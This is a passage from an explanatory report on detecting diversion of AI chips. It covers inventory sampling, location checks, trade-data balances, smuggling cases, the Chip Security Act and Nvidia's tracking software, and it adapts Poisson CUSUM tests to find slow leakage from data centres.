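Suppose 104 of the 20,800 chips at the example data centre (0.5%) are missing, and the inspector looks for a random sample of 1,000. On average, five of the sampled chips will be missing, which scales up to the correct total of 104, but the estimate has a standard deviation of about 45 chips. This is random error of the kind the nuclear tests handle, and the inspector can calculate it from the sample size without studying any instruments.

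How the differences are correlated depends on whether the inspector adjusts the register. If the inspector never adjusts it, each difference includes every chip lost since the register began, so the series behaves like the running total, CUMUF. Drawing a fresh random sample at each inspection makes the sampling errors in this series nearly independent. If the inspector resets the opening count to the latest estimate, each difference shows only new losses, but neighbouring differences share an estimate and are negatively correlated, as they are at a nuclear plant. The SITMUF transformation would remove that correlation.

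Remote location checks leave a different kind of remainder, made up of chips whose checks were inconclusive. In these checks, the chip, or software on its server, exchanges messages with a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and must go both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A slow network lengthens the delay and widens the possible area, which can make the result inconclusive.

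Many chips will not reply, since a server may be switched off, under repair or behind a firewall. Each term in the series is then the number of chips that should have replied from a permitted place minus the number that did. Most missing replies have innocent causes, and staff can explain many by asking the operator. The baseline rate is the number of missing replies per period that have innocent causes but remain unexplained. Unlike measurement error at a plant, this rate does not average zero, so the inspector has to subtract it before applying any of the earlier tests.

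Missing replies also come in groups. If an average of 40 chips a month go unexplained, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 6 when chips fail independently, but about 18 when they drop out as whole servers of eight. A firewall that blocks one site's messages every month adds a persistent error, much like an uncalibrated scale. Waiting several weeks before counting a silent chip as unexplained would remove many short outages, but it would also delay the detection of a theft.

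### National totals

A national balance built from production and trade data has the largest remainder. Trade statistics usually record value or weight in broad product categories, so an analyst has to convert them into chip counts. Suppose a country imports $4 billion worth of AI servers in a quarter. That is 100,000 chips at $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, but about 114,000 at $35,000. If the analyst uses the wrong price every quarter, the balance shows a false gain or loss of about 14,000 chips each time, and the running total of the error grows as steadily as a real leak would.

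Smuggling also corrupts the trade data. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that US prosecutors accuse the owner of a California company of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. If the last leg of such a route is not recorded as an export, the chips remain on the transit country's books, and only an independent closing count would reveal that they had left.

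Electricity use is a poor substitute for that count because the power a chip draws depends on its model and workload. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relays an argument from Tom's Hardware that power data could expose discrepancies between imports and actual operations, but that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators from power use alone.

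| Kind of account | What is left over when nothing is missing | Use of a sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Every serial number checked | Nothing, once staff have resolved the paperwork | None: investigate each missing chip |
| Sampled counts or location checks | Sampling error and unexplained missing replies, mostly random | Suitable, if the inspector knows the baseline rate |
| National totals | Large conversion and reporting errors, partly systematic | Possible, but only for large losses |

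### Innocent discrepancies and how common they are

Some innocent discrepancies reverse themselves. A shipment in transit on the closing date has left the sender's account but not yet entered the receiver's, so it looks like a loss in the combined balance until it arrives. A late report has the same effect. Other discrepancies persist until someone corrects them. If a supplier replaces a faulty accelerator and nobody updates the register, the old serial number stays missing and the new one is unknown. A mistyped serial number produces the same pair of errors. In both cases the total is right, so the inspector should compare lists of serial numbers as well as counts.

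Failures are the best measured of these sources, though the data cover computing faults, not inventories. Meta's report on its language model Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Meta attributed 148 to faulty accelerators and another 72 to their memory. These 220 interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The true replacement rate was probably lower, because a restart fixes some faults and one bad chip can cause several interruptions.

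*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) followed 1,056 accelerators at the Delta supercomputer in Illinois for two and a half years. Memory errors were about three times as frequent per chip on the newer H100s as on the older A100s, while other critical hardware had become more reliable. The study projected that larger systems would need about 5% spare capacity to cope with failures. Spares on a shelf cannot respond to a location check, so a register has to list them separately.

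A failed chip's replacement cancels out of the balance if staff record it properly, so failures add to the baseline rate of unexplained differences only when the records are wrong. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a site with 20,000 accelerators would replace about 150 a month. If one in fifty of those replacements were not recorded properly, an error rate chosen only for illustration, about three chips a month would be unexplained. Warranty-return rates for data-centre accelerators are largely commercial secrets, and published measurements of how often their inventory records are wrong are hard to find. An inspector would have to measure the baseline during a period when independent checks had shown that nothing was missing. Otherwise the baseline could include thefts and hide them, as can happen when an error model is trained on plant data.

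### How many chips smugglers have taken

Existing estimates of smuggling do not come from chip balances. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. The paper combines open-source evidence with a probabilistic model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

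The upper end of that range is tens of times the lower end. The range is useful for judging whether smuggling matters to policy, but it can't serve as an observation in a monthly series. Part of the argument that smuggling is large-scale is also indirect. CNAS argues that China has a long record of obtaining restricted American technology, and that the superior performance and supply of US chips give smugglers a strong incentive. The working paper has a section on how existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data.

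An earlier projection by CNAS (2023) also had a wide range. At its upper bound, smugglers could take about 4% of the world's AI chip production in 2025. CNAS warned that the figures involved "many subjective assessments" and mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was plausible. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, notes that CNAS thought in 2023 that the volume was still fairly low but expected it to grow. It says press investigations in 2024 appear to have confirmed this.

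Prosecutions give better evidence of how diversion works and how long it lasts, though they cover only the schemes that investigators found. The largest involves about $2.5 billion in servers containing Nvidia chips. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment dates the scheme's start to around October 2023. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker who had worked as a contractor for the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Two other men face charges that remain unproven; one is awaiting trial and the other is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant.

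A company in Southeast Asia allegedly placed the orders, and others repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the purchases ran through 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the total value, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. An inspector would therefore have needed to prepare for both a protracted loss over two years and an abrupt one within a few weeks, since the same scheme involved both.

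Prosecutors also say that Sun and another broker set up thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers. The Indian Express dates the staging to December 2025, when the real servers were already in China. A count of working chips would have shown a very large difference in the buyer's account, which the dummy servers were meant to make appear to be zero.

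In the California case, the alleged shipments ran from 2023 to 2024, and the arrest came in October 2026. Because of such long delays, prosecutions are no substitute for timely inventory accounts, even though investigators may notice a diversion earlier and wait to gather evidence.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a law, the Chip Security Act, that could supply some of the missing counts. Legislators introduced it in May 2025, and by November 2026 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final package. Congress had not yet passed that package, though it has passed a defence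 bill every year for half a century.

The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in the House in June shows how the law might work, although the final text may differ. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The permitted mechanisms include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
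- periodic statements by a trusted company that it has accounted for all its chips
- location checks by exchanging signals with a trusted server

On-site inventories could provide the closing count in a chip balance, but a company's statement that every chip is accounted for would not, because it is only a yes-or-no answer. The amendment would also let the department require a report whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country. A monthly count of those reports would be very close to the series a sequential test needs.

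Huizenga's amendment would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The requirements cover chips sent abroad but not those inside the United States, so the record would probably not be enough to calculate a worldwide balance. The amendment would not require the department to demand a remote off switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. If the bill became law in December 2026, the final rule would be due a year later.

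### Location checks by chip makers

The industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's questions.

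On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors more than 100,000 accelerators (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are firms that specialize in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still there.

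The operator installs a program on each server, which sends operating data to a service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses those data and communication delays to check whether a chip is where it should be. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the system works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the last two. That would exclude the H100 and H200, Hopper chips that are both named in the $2.5 billion indictment.

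The 100,000 chips already covered are fewer than CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. TecnoAndroid also points out that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the system catches diversion. The system's value for accounting depends on how Nvidia treats chips that do not report. A smuggler would not run the software, so Nvidia would have to compare the chips that report with those it has sold to each customer, and follow up on the rest. Nvidia has not announced a timetable for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties.

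Even perfect location data would not reveal a Chinese company renting time on chips in another country. The chips would not move, so the difference between recorded and actual inventory there would still be zero.

### Who collects a chip balance

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to publish a periodic chip balance, and no public programme appears to collect all the figures needed to calculate one. Operators keep asset registers, and chip makers know what they have sold, but an outside inspector would need both sets of information.

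A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 comes closest to providing a regular record of deliveries. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients with headquarters in the United States, subject to reporting. Law firms differ on who must report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a monthly duty on the recipients, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places it on whoever exports or transfers the chips. This matters for accounting because a seller can report only what it has shipped, while a recipient could also report what it still has.

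Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose how many accelerators they import. Its trade minister said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Import figures alone would not show that the chips had left. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the requirement will cover only chips subject to US export controls, and that the government expects to present its data-centre bill in 2027. An analyst it quotes points out that companies that only rent out space and power may know little about who uses the chips.

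*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes better records of chip shipments from seller to buyer. The US government would certify distributors, approve carriers in advance and require digital waybills, and carriers would report to the export-control agency. These records would reduce errors in the delivery and transfer terms, but someone would still have to count the chips after they arrived.

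Proposals for international agreements go further. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines a system for verifying compliance with rules on large AI training runs. It includes monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty under which states would gather their AI chips in declared facilities open to monitoring.

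Either arrangement would need an opening count, which may be the hardest figure to obtain. If a state leaves 5,000 chips out of its first declaration, they never enter the balance, so it can't show them as missing. Inspectors could look for them by comparing the declarations with chip makers' production and sales records, but chips already smuggled across several borders would be difficult to assign to any country. The register would be more reliable for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory.

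## Testing for slow leakage of AI chips

Even if an inspector gets a regular count of missing AI chips, that count is always a whole number and never falls below zero, whereas the nuclear tests assume normally distributed errors.

A hypothetical data centre has 20,000 accelerators, and in an average quarter its staff cannot explain 40 missing chips. Each chip is counted only in the quarter when it goes missing, then comes off the register. The inspector wants to know whether someone has started taking an extra 10 chips each quarter.

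### Page's test for counts

If chips go missing independently and at a steady rate, the number per quarter follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a baseline rate of 40 chips, σ is √40, or about 6.3. Let μ₀ be the baseline rate and μ₁ the rate with a leak. For a quarter with x missing chips, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is:

x ln(μ₁/μ₀) − (μ₁ − μ₀)

Dividing by ln(μ₁/μ₀) leaves x − k, where:

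k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀)

This k replaces the midpoint used as the allowance for normally distributed data. The rest of Page's test is unchanged. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) credits this version to J. M. Lucas, who published it in *Counted Data CUSUM's* (1985).

At the data centre, k is 10/ln(50/40), or 44.8 chips. A threshold h of about 17 chips should give a 5% false alarm probability over three years, according to Siegmund's approximation adapted to Poisson counts. The test then detects a leak of 10 chips a quarter after about four quarters on average, when about 40 chips have gone. For example, counts of 51, 47, 44, 52 and 49 would take the score from zero to 6.2, 8.4, 7.6, 14.8 and 19.0, and raise an alarm in the fifth quarter. An inspector who judged each quarter separately, with the same false alarm probability, would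 not raise an alarm until a quarter's count reached 58.

The inspector has to choose μ₁ without knowing the size of the leak. Astronomers have the same problem when they search for gamma-ray bursts in photon counts. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022) points out that Page's test needs a grid of assumed burst sizes to cover every possibility, and develops a version that handles an unknown size. For chips, two or three allowances would probably be enough, since Page's test tolerates a moderately wrong guess.

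An inspector who checks a random sample of serial numbers can update the score after each chip. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives the allowance for such pass-or-fail data, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the fractions missing without and with a leak:

k = −ln[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)] / ln[θ₁(1 − θ₀)/(θ₀(1 − θ₁))]

If 0.5% of chips are normally missing and the inspector wants to detect a rise to 1%, k is 0.0072. Each missing chip adds 0.9928 to the score and each found chip subtracts 0.0072, so one missing chip offsets about 138 found ones.

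Both versions assume that chips go missing one at a time. If they go missing only as whole eight-chip servers, the inspector should count servers, with a baseline of five a quarter and an allowance of 5.6.

### The limit set by the baseline

A leak of 10 chips a quarter removes 120 chips in 12 quarters. The baseline total over that time is 480, with a standard deviation of 22, so the excess is 5.5σ and a test of the total would almost certainly detect it.

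That calculation assumes that the inspector knows the baseline exactly. Suppose that the estimate of 40 has a standard error of 10%, or 4 chips a quarter. If the true rate is 44, the count will exceed expectations by 4 chips every quarter for innocent reasons. The uncertainty in the baseline therefore does what a systematic error does at a nuclear plant. If u is that uncertainty and δ is the leak, both in chips per quarter, the excess after n quarters in standard deviations is:

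nδ / √(nμ₀ + n²u²)

As n grows, this approaches δ/u and never exceeds it.

| Quarters | 10 chips a quarter, baseline known | 10 chips a quarter, baseline uncertain by 10% | 4 chips a quarter, baseline uncertain by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6σ | 1.3σ | 0.5σ |
| 4 | 3.2σ | 2.0σ | 0.8σ |
| 12 | 5.5σ | 2.3σ | 0.9σ |
| 40 | 10σ | 2.4σ | 1.0σ |
| Limit | None | 2.5σ | 1.0σ |

At a 5% false alarm probability, a limit of 2.5σ means that the total never has more than an 80% chance of revealing the larger leak. The chance of revealing the smaller leak never exceeds 26%. To detect a leak with 95% probability in the long run, the inspector has to know the baseline to within 7.6% for the larger leak and 3% for the smaller one.

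If chips go missing independently, estimating the baseline to within 3% would take 28 clean quarters, or seven years. It would take more than fifty years if they go missing in servers of eight. The baseline is unlikely to stay constant for that long, partly because it depends on the size of the site. If the data centre grows from 20,000 chips to 25,000, the expected number of unexplained chips rises from 40 to 50, the same increase the leak would cause. Heidema and colleagues mention the same weakness in disease surveillance, where more travellers bring home more infections even if the risk to each has not changed. An inspector can correct for growth by using the rate per thousand chips, but a new chip model or a change of network software could alter that rate too.

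The limit is less severe for a leak that starts later. After 12 clean quarters, the inspector can compare new counts with the site's own past. If the innocent rate has stayed constant, 12 more quarters with 10 extra chips each differ from the first 12 by 3.9σ. Page's test on transformed differences had the same advantage in the Karlsruhe comparison.

Errors in the baseline also affect Page's test. With k at 44.8 and h at 17, false alarms come about every 230 quarters on average if the true baseline is 40. If it is 44, they come about every 19 quarters. If it is 36, false alarms almost disappear, but the average time to detect the 10-chip leak rises from about four quarters to nine.

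Heidema and colleagues measured this problem in simulations with average counts of 0.1, 1 and 10 per period. When they set the threshold as though the estimated baseline were exact, false alarms were more frequent than intended in 40% to 60% of cases. They cite a recommendation by Testik to collect at least 200 baseline periods, which would take 50 years at one count a quarter. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) found that estimating the baseline still had a substantial effect on normally distributed data, even with 1,000 past observations.

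Their remedy is to calculate an upper confidence limit for the baseline rate and choose a threshold that is high enough even if the true rate is at that limit. If the data centre has recorded 480 unexplained chips over 12 clean quarters, the 95% upper limit is 43.1 a quarter. Using this limit raises the threshold h from about 17 to 38 and doubles the average detection time to about eight quarters. This controls false alarms reliably, provided the rate is stable, but another 40 chips are lost on average before the test detects the leak.

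It is better to reduce the baseline. Mislaid chips, unlike smuggled ones, may turn up later. If staff kept searching and explained nine in ten of the innocent cases within six months, four a quarter would remain unexplained. A leak of 10 chips would then be about 5σ in a single quarter, though the inspector would learn of it six months late. Nuclear inspectors cannot do this, because they cannot recognize a particular gram of plutonium when it reappears.

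### Which test for which leak

The table compares the tests over 12 quarters when the inspector knows the baseline is 40. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. GEMUF here is the sum of the squared differences from 40, each divided by 40.

| Test | 10 chips every quarter | 4 chips every quarter | 30 chips in one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each quarter separately | 85% | 26% | 93% |
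| Total, tested once at the end | over 99% | 70% | 40% |
| Page's test, k = 44.8 and h = 17 | over 95% | about 40% | at least 85% |
| GEMUF, tested once at the end | 98% | 30% | about 85% |

The total is the best test for a steady leak as long as the inspector knows the baseline. If the baseline is uncertain by 10%, the total's chance of detecting the leaks in the first two columns falls to 73% and 23%, and its chance of detecting the single removal falls to 14%.

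Page's test is the safer choice when a leak may start at any time. GEMUF is good at detecting one large removal, but so is testing each quarter separately, which is simpler.

### How large the known leaks are

A loss of 10 chips a quarter is tiny compared with published estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, with a 90% range of 110,000 to 751,000. If each leaking data centre lost 10 chips a quarter, it would take 7,000 of them to lose 280,000 chips in a year.

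The cases that have come to light don't look like slow leakage. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions contains about 157,000 chips, and two cases, the Super Micro scheme and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of them. At the small end, the list includes a college student with six chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. A gap of about 50,000 chips is obvious without a sequential test, though it still needs an explanation. The explanation may be partly innocent, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were diverted.

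Large schemes are probably overrepresented in the list because they are easier to find. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been discovered. Many slow leaks could therefore have gone unnoticed, but there is no direct evidence of them.

An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* disputed the scale of diversion, calling it insignificant, at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Even a share that small could be detectable at a single site. If the hypothetical data centre lost 0.5% of its chips in a year, or 25 a quarter, the excess after four quarters would be 4.9σ with a baseline uncertain by 10%. The research firm SemiAnalysis, by contrast, estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling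 of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to about 1.5 million chips at 1,000 watts each, though SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count.

Leakage would be much harder to detect with a worldwide balance than with a balance for a single site. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. Its median estimate of leakage in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 120,000 a quarter. Detecting leakage at that rate with 95% probability in the long run would require keeping the error that repeats from quarter to quarter below about 36,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of around 22 million, so this limit is less than 0.2% of the stock. Balances built from trade values are far less accurate than that.

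### Evading the count, and what inspectors can do

All of this assumes that the count is honest. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege the dummy servers were physical replicas of the company's products. Counting them as real servers would have kept the difference at zero.

The reliability of a chip count depends on who does it. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors record chip identifiers and compare them with declared inventories. This would detect replicas if the inspectors are independent and the check requires a response from the chip itself.

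Evidence from outside the operator's books is harder to falsify. Yılmaz and colleagues used shipment times and power consumption to find secret uranium production, and power could also expose dummy servers. A thousand real servers, each with eight 1,000-watt chips, would draw 8 megawatts under full load, while dummies would draw almost nothing. The same check would miss a slow leak, because losing ten chips from an inventory of 20,000 would reduce the load by only about 10 kilowatts, or 0.05%.

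Another comparison uses customs records from two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. At $40,000 per accelerator, the $3.2 billion gap equals about 80,000 chips. The pattern is consistent with smuggling, as Epoch AI says, but does not prove it, because the two countries may classify or value the same goods differently.

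Chips that leave the supply chain before anyone registers them never enter a balance. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group that traces illicit trade, warns that its tally of diverted chips almost certainly understates the total because it includes only those named in the documents and trade data it could obtain. The remedy is to start the register at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firms document every transfer along the supply chain and that inspectors monitor chip factories and audit their inventories.

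Searches at the destination can also find chips that are not in any register. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 restricted B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through Nvidia's monitoring software. If such searches also revealed serial numbers, investigators could trace each chip to its first buyer and would know how far off that buyer's balance was.

If a leak began before monitoring did, the baseline already includes it, and a baseline that is updated with new data can come to include later leaks too. *FluBreaks*, a system for detecting influenza outbreaks, compares each week with the average of seven earlier weeks, skipping the week immediately before. This suits epidemics because they rise quickly. A constant leak, however, would affect every week in the baseline after eight weeks, and would then count as normal.

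Comparing similar data centres can reveal one that has always leaked, because its losses would stand out against those of sites that do not leak, even if they never changed. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* describes an automated CUSUM for the British health service that detects medical practices whose prescribing changes relative to that of their peers. Comparing data centres fails if the sites differ for innocent reasons or if most of them are leaking. Checking every serial number at the start is more reliable and only needs to be done once.

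Smugglers can also spread their purchases over many holders so that no site loses much. Suppose each of 100 sites has a baseline of 40 and loses one chip a quarter. The quarterly loss is 0.16σ at any one site. Across all the sites, the quarterly excess is 100 chips against a standard deviation of 63, and the cumulative excess reaches 5.5σ after 12 quarters if the inspector knows the baselines. If each baseline is uncertain by 10% and the errors are independent, pooling raises the limit from 0.25σ to 2.5σ. The limit stays at 0.25σ if all the sites share the same error, perhaps because the same software fault stops chips from reporting at every site.

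Pooling also hides a leak confined to one site, so the inspector would need to test both the individual sites and the pooled data, and divide the false alarm probability between the two levels. It does not cover buyers too small to keep a register either. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets a more modest goal of verifying that there are not many advanced chips at undeclared locations. Under that goal, a few chips in private hands would not count as a failure.

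A dishonest operator could record stolen chips as failed ones. At the failure rate derived from Meta's data, a site with 20,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a quarter, with a standard deviation of at least 21, so ten false failures would be too few to notice. But the inspector can ask to see the scrapped units. If 10 of the 450 are missing each quarter and the inspector asks for 50 at random, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is about 70% in the first quarter and 99% within a year. The operator might present broken chips from elsewhere with altered labels, and inspectors cannot authenticate a dead chip cryptographically, so they would need markings that are hard to copy or a rule that failed chips go back to the maker.

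### Experience with drugs and disease counts

Published trials of these tests on counted inventories are hard to find. Hospitals are a close comparison because they record controlled drugs dose by dose, and staff sometimes steal the drugs. *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices* describes such theft as not rare and often underreported. Waste records are the weakest. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals*, a letter about a San Francisco hospital, describes drug disposal as a trust-based "honor system". Records of scrapped chips would also depend on trust if nobody examined the chips.

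Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, combined records of purchases, stock, dispensing, administration and waste from ten hospitals. They trained software to score the risk of each drug movement, then ran it on 27.9 million past transactions. The software flagged all 22 nurses the hospitals already knew had stolen drugs, a median of 74 days before the hospitals began investigating them.

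The result is weaker than it sounds. The software treated roughly the riskiest 2% of transactions as suspicious. The records covered about 20,800 staff, who averaged about 1,340 transactions each, so an average employee would have had about 27 flagged. At one health system, the earliest alert for four of the nine known thieves came in the first three weeks of the data, as one would expect if the software eventually flagged nearly everyone. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms in the historical data, and two of the six authors worked for the company that sells the software.

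Their figures on investigation time are more useful for chips. Matching one employee's records took 4 to 20 hours by hand and, according to users, 10 to 30 minutes once the records were in one database. A chip inspector who could match sales, deliveries, location checks and scrapped units by serial number would explain more of the missing chips, which would lower the baseline of unexplained losses and make a leak easier to detect.

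Disease surveillance provides a fairer trial of the count test itself. Heidema and colleagues applied it to 934 cases of chikungunya, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, among travellers returning from 86 countries. They used three years of four-week counts as the baseline and monitored the next seven years. The test raised 26 alarms with ordinary thresholds, 12 of them false. Using thresholds that allowed for the uncertain baselines reduced this to 10 alarms, one of them false, but missed five outbreaks that the ordinary thresholds had caught.

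Heidema and colleagues left out the Caribbean because a large outbreak there had overlapped with the baseline years. They knew which countries to exclude because other scientists had documented that outbreak. A chip inspector would have no such record of past thefts.
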